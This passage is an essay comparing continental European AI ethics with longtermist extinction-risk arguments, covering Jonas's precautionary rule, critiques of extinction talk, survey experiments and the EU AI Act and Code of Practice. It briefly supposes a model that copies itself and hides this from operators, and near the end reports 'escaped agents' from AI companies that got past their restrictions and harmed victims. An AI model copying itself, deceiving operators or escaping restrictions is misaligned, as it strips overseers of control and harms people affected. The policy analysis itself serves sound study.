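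Fritz objects that longtermists make arbitrary probabilities look objective, and that people trying to prevent an unlikely disaster get no feedback about whether their work is succeeding. This is a fair criticism of anyone who claims to know that spending $1 billion reduces the risk by 0.001 percentage points. But he goes too far in concluding that we can reliably affect only the present. People who bury nuclear waste badly can be fairly sure of harming someone later. Doubts about probabilities also don't show that a danger is small. If nobody can estimate the risk, Jonas's rule becomes more attractive because, as Bertrand Guillaume explains, the mere possibility of a catastrophe is enough for it to apply.

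But then the rule is little help when every option could end in catastrophe. A system for deflecting asteroids could save humanity from an impact, but someone could also use it to steer an asteroid towards Earth, so the rule seems to forbid both building it and not building it. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein has made the same objection to strong versions of the precautionary principle.

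A follower of Jonas can answer that Jonas allowed great risks to avert the greatest evil. This answer helps when only one option threatens humanity, but when both do, people have to compare probabilities. AI companies often present their own choice as the second kind when they say that a less careful competitor will build superintelligence if they don't.

Jonas's rule gives clear guidance to governments acting together. Human beings have survived natural dangers for about 3,000 centuries, so the natural risk of extinction is probably well below one in a thousand per century. If every country gave up a technology with a 1 per cent risk of extinction, humanity would therefore be left with a much smaller risk, unless the technology was its only protection against some other man-made danger. The rule gives much less guidance to a single company or country that expects others to go ahead with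 the technology.

### How much advice on AI depends on this

As long as the risk from AI is as high as many researchers now believe, this dispute makes little difference to what governments should do first. Bostrom's calculation, Jonas's ban and the state's duty to protect life, which the Bundesverfassungsgericht derived from dignity, all support slowing the AI race, testing systems before release and giving someone the power to stop a dangerous project. None of these measures requires killing an innocent person or counting people not yet born.

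The dispute matters more for budgets if the risk is very small, since the case for putting AI first then depends on future people.

It also matters in an emergency. In 2023 Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike. By the German court's reasoning, an empty data centre would resemble an aircraft with nobody on board, and operators who knowingly continued a deadly project might resemble hijackers. The cleaners and the people living next door would be like the passengers. A German government could not authorise killing them in peacetime, unless the constitution contains a duty of sacrifice, which the judges left undecided.

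The sharpest conflict would come if safety research succeeded. Suppose developers could show that a superintelligence carried a risk of one in a thousand and that further research would not reduce it. Someone who followed Bostrom's arithmetic would probably want them to build it, for the sake of everyone who might benefit. Jonas would still oppose building it, unless humanity needed it in order to survive.

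## Whether talk of extinction displaces rights and present harms

Many European critics would refuse to discuss how much risk of extinction is acceptable. They think AI is already harming people, and that the time parliaments spend on superintelligence is taken away from those people. This dispute can partly be settled by measurement, unlike those about what machines are and whether the value of lives can be added together. If talk of extinction pushes other concerns aside, the effect should show in what people worry about and what governments put into law.

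### The critics' case

The philosopher Michele Loi set out in detail the charge that talk of extinction displaces rights and present harms, in a position paper written with Müller and Spielkamp for AlgorithmWatch in September 2025. All three accept that AI carries long-term risks, but they object to how talk of superintelligence changes a political debate.

Critics argue that people who treat superintelligence as inevitable present a decision as a fact. Citizens then ask only how to align the system they expect, instead of which AI systems they want, who should build them and within what limits. Critics also argue that extinction seems a neutral subject because nobody favours it, while discrimination and data centres' water use force politicians to take sides. These present harms are also harder to quantify, so they get lower priority.

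Loi, Müller and Spielkamp add that this suits AI companies. If a superintelligence stays under control, the companies keep their profits, and if it doesn't, profits no longer matter. A company can also look responsible by funding safety research while it puts off questions about its energy use or about chatbots that manipulate users' feelings. As an example of influence, they cite an Open Philanthropy fellowship that placed Max Katz with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the US Senate's work on AI policy.

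The critics' complaint about inevitability fits Sam Altman, whom they quote as confident that OpenAI knows how to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). They also count Yudkowsky's 2023 article in *Time* as a gloomier kind of determinism, but he wrote it to demand that governments shut down AI development, which makes sense only if governments can do so. Their point about neutrality is better, because the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic could easily sign a 2023 statement on reducing the risk of extinction from AI when it didn't say who would have to give something up.

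The Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *The Discourse on Existential Risks of Artificial Intelligence* tells readers to "follow the money". The foundation, which is close to Germany's liberal Free Democrats, traces the panic about AI to donors around effective altruism, including Moskovitz, Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur later convicted of fraud. It also asks who advises politicians, so that a debate still dominated by the Anglo-American world does not enter Europe "unnoticed".

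The foundation's best example of this influence is SB 1047, a California bill that the Center for AI Safety helped draft. It would have required developers of the largest models to test them and made those developers liable for catastrophes. But OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. That month he also signed several laws against deepfakes, a present harm. The companies' opposition also counts against AlgorithmWatch's claim that talk of extinction has no downside for them.

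Voters should know who pays for research, but the source of the money doesn't show whether a warning is true. Geoffrey Hinton's worry didn't depend on a donor. He left a well-paid job at Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely.

In *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres argue that seven movements belong together: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism (the initials give the bundle its name). The movements share members, donors and the hope that technology will produce beings better than today's humans, a hope Gebru and Torres trace to twentieth-century eugenics. They argue that the people racing to build AGI and many of those warning about it come from the same circles, and that companies use the language of safety to avoid answering for systems that concentrate power and harm marginalised people.

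Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument. Engineers test a bridge or a drug for the conditions in which people will use it. A system meant to do everything has no such conditions, so nobody can show that it is safe. Gebru and Torres therefore recommend building systems for specific purposes. This is a good argument, but it supports people who fear AGI at least as much as people who call that fear a distraction.

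In Menhard's interview *An odd and peculiar ideology*, Torres explains how someone might come to neglect the present. Bostrom once wrote that from the perspective of humankind as a whole, the worst disasters of the last century, including the Second World War, were "mere ripples". Torres says that someone who adopts that perspective may regard a climate disaster that kills tens of millions as a hiccup, provided humanity survives. Torres also fears that a believer might one day justify killing people for the sake of a future utopia.

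The first danger follows from Bostrom's arithmetic if people apply it without any other moral rule. But Torres infers this danger from what longtermists have written. Whether people who hear about extinction care less about present harms is a separate question.

### A review from Karlsruhe

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) examined whether academic papers make existential risk from AI plausible enough to deserve politicians' attention. They drew on vision assessment and on Nordmann's criticism of speculative ethics. All three work at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, to which Grunwald's institute belongs, and a German federal ministry funded the study.

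On 27 September 2024, three researchers searched the academic databases Scopus and Web of Science for work that combined AI with terms such as "existential risk" and "human extinction". They found 233 items, 45 of which were duplicates. They checked the abstracts of the other 188 and kept 110 papers, then dropped 29 more while reading, which left 81 peer-reviewed papers in English. At least two of the researchers read each paper.

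Many of the papers define AI as a rival to humans that has won at chess and Go and will go on winning. A considerable share link the danger to consciousness or sentience without showing how a machine would acquire either. Calculations of dates and probabilities are common, and Bareis and colleagues think such numbers make guesses look like measurements. Almost no paper discusses what AI depends on, such as chips, data centres, investment and politics. One exception describes the corporate market as a superintelligence that already manipulates people and whose only goal is a return on capital.

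Bareis and colleagues conclude that these futures are closer to "wishful worries", problems it would be nice to have, than to dangers policymakers must prioritise. They want researchers and politicians to focus more on how AI is embedded in society now.

The review's sample is too narrow to support this conclusion. The review states that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate, but excludes them on the expectation that indexed journals contain more rigorous arguments. It therefore omits Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Carlsmith's report and everything on LessWrong, where people in the field make much of their case. Bostrom's and Carlsmith's arguments for the danger do not depend on AI being conscious.

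The finding about chips would also look different in a wider sample. Researchers who worry about catastrophic AI have written a great deal about chips, because governments can count them and control who buys them. Girish Sastry and colleagues published a long paper on this in early 2024, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that their databases do not cover every view. They also mostly use words such as "many" instead of saying how many of the 81 papers they mean.

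As evidence that progress will slow down, Bareis and colleagues cite Thorstad, who expects shortages and the laws of physics to limit it. They also distrust benchmarks, including a very hard test called Humanity's Last Exam, whose name they find threatening. In early 2025 the best model scored 8 per cent on it. In November 2026 Anthropic reported a score of 74 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, which was allowed to use tools. Bareis and colleagues are right that an exam score is little evidence of an ability to run a hospital or a state, but progress has not slowed yet.

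Their account of who promotes concern about existential risk contains a serious mistake. They list the investor Marc Andreessen with Altman, Bostrom and Ord as longtermist proponents, and write that his and Peter Thiel's ties to Vice President JD Vance helped move the subject to the centre of American policy. But Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) names "existential risk" among the ideas he blames for demoralising society, and his firm campaigned against SB 1047. Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. The Naumann Foundation more accurately writes that the Trump administration sees AI safety as belonging to the past.

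Andreessen's manifesto puts "tech ethics" on the same list of enemies as existential risk. He evidently sees both ethicists and existential risk researchers as people who want to slow him down. Someone who counts him as a longtermist will miss how much the two groups have to lose from the same opponents.

### No threshold for the worst outcomes

Existential risk researchers can reply that the continental tradition has no rule for the worst outcomes. Suppose a company's tests show that its new model can copy itself to other computers and hide this from its operators. A government official then needs to know whether the company may keep training the model, who can order it to stop, and what evidence would let it resume.

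Müller and Spielkamp offer the official little help. They propose assessing how AI affects fundamental rights, involving the public more, and studying AI in particular places and uses. For example, AlgorithmWatch has examined whether chatbots' safeguards against election misinformation protected regional candidates in Germany. They also promise "robust guardrails for the uncertain future", but they name no capability that would trigger them, no test a model must pass and no design rule. The German Ethics Council left superintelligence aside, and Leo's call to disarm AI mainly concerns people's motives.

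Continental European ethics can produce strict rules, as the German constitution shows. But most of these rules forbid certain ways of treating people, so they don't set how capable a machine may become before its makers must prove they can control it. AI safety researchers propose such limits, although AI companies wrote many of the ones now in use and can loosen them when a competitor catches up.

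A June 2023 editorial in *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" because AI poses risks today. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies with a principle from risk management. The more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Families follow this principle when they insure their houses against fires that will probably never happen, and they still repair leaking roofs.

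Work on present harms may even reduce the risk of extinction. Müller and Spielkamp describe a chain of events in which rights violations weaken democracy, weakened democracies fail to cooperate, and humanity is then unable to deal with a threat to its existence. They suspect that longtermists neglect such chains because simpler ones are easier to model. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) makes a similar case in the language of existential risk research, arguing that today's AI systems can make other existential risks worse, on top of the harm they already do. If so, anyone who neglected rights in order to prevent extinction would be overlooking a possible cause of it.

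### What headlines about extinction do to people's worries

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tests the charge that talk of extinction distracts the public from AI's present harms. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

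Most participants saw five headlines with short introductions. Some read only about existential risks, some only about immediate risks, and some only about AI's benefits. A control group saw no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the headlines would differ between groups in content but not in writing quality. The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed people's ratings compared with the control group. It marks a change as clear if it remained statistically significant after correcting for the large number of tests.

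| What people rated | Scale | First test | Repeated in June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 (clear) | +0.25 (clear) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18 (clear) | +0.12 (unclear) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | +0.36 (unclear) | +0.07 (unclear) |
| Impact of immediate harm if it occurs | 1 to 10 | −0.42 (borderline) | +0.11 (unclear) |

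Ratings of immediate harm, which should have fallen if stories about extinction distracted people, fell only once, in May, when people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter somewhat less. This did not happen again in June with a larger sample. In February, the same kind of story made people think AI was more capable of causing immediate harm. Participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, even after reading about extinction.

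The experiments are good evidence about how individuals react to a few headlines. They can't show what years of news coverage do, and the people who rated both kinds of harm highly did not have to prioritize one over the other, as a minister with limited time does. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore takes the result as evidence against a simple distraction effect on individuals, and leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The effect on funding is hard to judge because nobody knows where the money would otherwise have gone. Donors who support AI safety because they fear extinction would not necessarily have given to AlgorithmWatch instead.

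Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that warnings centred on extinction have not mobilised people for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They report that concern rises when a message is about jobs, relationships or mental health, which they checked by testing messages on 1,063 people. If they are right, people who fear extinction have a practical reason to talk about present harms as well.

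Another version of the charge is that frightening stories make AI look powerful, attract investors, and so lead to more harmful products. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* offers a simpler explanation for the boom, in which ChatGPT drew interest and investment into generative AI, and the faster development that followed made more people worry about existential risk.

### What the EU's experts removed from their guidelines

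The EU's rules on AI are a better test of what happens in institutions, because companies, rights groups and people worried about superintelligence all wanted their concerns included in the same documents, and the drafters had limited time.

In 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 experts to write ethics guidelines. The draft it published that December included a short passage on long-term concerns, such as conscious machines, machines that make their own moral judgements, and AGI that improves itself without supervision. In a footnote, the experts warned that such an AGI might lose its alignment with human values even if its designers had built them in carefully. They called all these concerns speculative and perhaps very improbable, but thought the possible harm was large enough to justify research. They also noted that the passage had been highly controversial among them.

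Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher and one of the few ethicists in the group, worked on this subject and on "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. The red lines, which he drew up with Urs Bergmann of the online retailer Zalando, included research on autonomous weapons, scoring citizens, and AI systems that hide what they are. Häggström, an existential risk researcher, wrote in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019) that he and Metzinger had also prepared some text together for the guidelines, but none of it reached the final version.

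The group presented its final guidelines on 8 April 2019, after receiving more than 500 comments, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The group had dropped both the red lines and the passage on long-term risks. Klöver and Fanta report in *No red lines* that industry representatives, who made up half the group if one includes lobby associations, got the term "red lines" deleted. The ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi threatened to withdraw if the passage on long-term risks stayed in. Only a footnote remained, stating that some members took such risks seriously and many others considered them unrealistic.

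In March, Metzinger (2019) had already told an audience at the European Parliament that the guidelines were "strongly industry-dominated". He still thought them the best in the world on the subject, according to the extracts in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*. In DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019), Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, who led the industry association, called the guidelines a breakthrough and praised the group's diversity. A consumer advocate in the group told Klöver and Fanta that Bonefeld-Dahl had made sure the red lines disappeared. Access Now's *Laying down the law on AI* supported the guidelines' aims but called the guidelines only a first step, since companies were free to ignore them.

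If talk of extinction had displaced rights and present harms, it should have gained the space they lost. In 2019 both lost space, because companies opposed absolute bans and two prominent ethicists wanted superintelligence left out.

The Commission's next document, a White Paper setting out plans for future law, disappointed the ethicists even more. The Commission published it in February 2020 without waiting for the group's final results. In *Und was ist mit der Ethik?*, Metzinger and Coeckelbergh complained that the group's members had to learn about the paper from the press. They wrote that ethics had almost vanished from the plan, that it ignored autonomous weapons, and that the ethicists had been "nothing but a fig leaf". They did praise the proposal to assess risky AI systems before companies sell them in Europe.

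The most useful objection from Metzinger and Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher in Vienna, was to how the Commission defined risk. The Commission wanted strict rules only for certain sectors, such as health and transport. The two replied that attractive applications easily move from one sector to another and that risks change over time. Less than three years later, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which people use across sectors.

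### Systemic risk in the AI Act

The AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, sorts most systems by use but has separate rules for general-purpose models. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", a large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. The law presumes that a model has this risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

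The EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk covers both traditions' concerns, since it includes harm to public safety and to fundamental rights. The risks mentioned in its preamble include models that escape human control and models that discriminate.

Bareis and colleagues point out that Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, repeated the warning about extinction in a speech in September 2023. Negotiators agreed on the Act three months later, so some of them had surely heard it. But the rules that protect rights became stronger too. Legislators added bans that were not in the Commission's 2021 proposal, such as those on software that infers employees' emotions and on collecting images of faces from the internet to build recognition databases. They also required public authorities to assess the effect on fundamental rights before using many high-risk systems. A company can be fined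 up to 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover for breaking one of the Act's bans, compared with 3 per cent for breaking the rules on general-purpose models.

Rights groups did lose important arguments, above all about exceptions for the police and border authorities. National governments had demanded those exceptions for reasons unrelated to superintelligence. Late in the negotiations, France, Germany and Italy also tried to replace binding rules for general-purpose models with self-regulation, because they wanted to protect European AI companies.

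### The Code of Practice

The best evidence for displacement comes from the Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Companies can sign it to show they comply with the Act's rules for general-purpose models. Independent experts drafted it, and Bareis and colleagues mention that Yoshua Bengio chaired one working group.

The first draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, in November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination as a main systemic risk, alongside loss of control. The third draft, four months later, moved discrimination to a second list of risks that companies might consider. The European office of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, objected that this made assessing risks to fundamental rights optional.

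In the final Code, companies with the most capable models must always examine four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. Companies also have to look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but they judge for themselves whether they have found any.

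The drafters thus kept loss of control but not discrimination. They had a reasonable argument, because discrimination usually happens when somebody uses a system, for example to choose between job applicants, and the Act has other rules for employers and welfare offices. But a bias in a popular model can affect applicants at thousands of companies, and the model's developer is much better placed to find it than a small firm that uses the model to sort applications.

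The argument became weaker in November 2025, when the Commission proposed delaying many of those other rules by up to sixteen months from their original start date of August 2026. It said that technical standards were not ready and businesses needed relief. Anyone who had accepted the narrower Code because they expected the rest of the Act to protect job applicants and welfare claimants now had good reason to complain.

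Competition explains this delay much better than fear of extinction does. According to the Naumann Foundation, the Chinese company DeepSeek alarmed American politicians and AI companies in January 2025 with a cheap and capable model, and the alarm spread to Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, promised to look for reporting duties to cut. In Washington, Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office. The order covered dangerous capabilities as well as discrimination and privacy, so both groups of scholars lost protections they cared about.

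The evidence therefore supports a small part of the critics' charge, since loss of control displaced discrimination on one important list. Most of the rights groups' losses in these years were to governments and companies that wanted fewer rules of any kind.

### The first investigations

The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The Next Web reported in August that the Commission can inspect a model, restrict its access to the European market and fine its developer. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI over their escaped agents. Those investigations could begin before the end of December.

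Critics could fairly object if the Commission used its new powers only on escaped agents and never examined a model for discrimination. But it has used another law, the Digital Services Act, to investigate a present harm. In January 2026 it opened an investigation into sexualised images of real people that Elon Musk's chatbot Grok had produced.

The escaped agents are also a present harm. When Metzinger's group argued about loss of control in 2018, it was speculative, and most members did not want it in the text. By the end of 2026 it had victims, including Hugging Face. Investigators will have to establish who at the AI companies was responsible, as AlgorithmWatch would want. They will also need people who have worked on AI safety to find out how the agents got past their restrictions and whether future agents could do the same.
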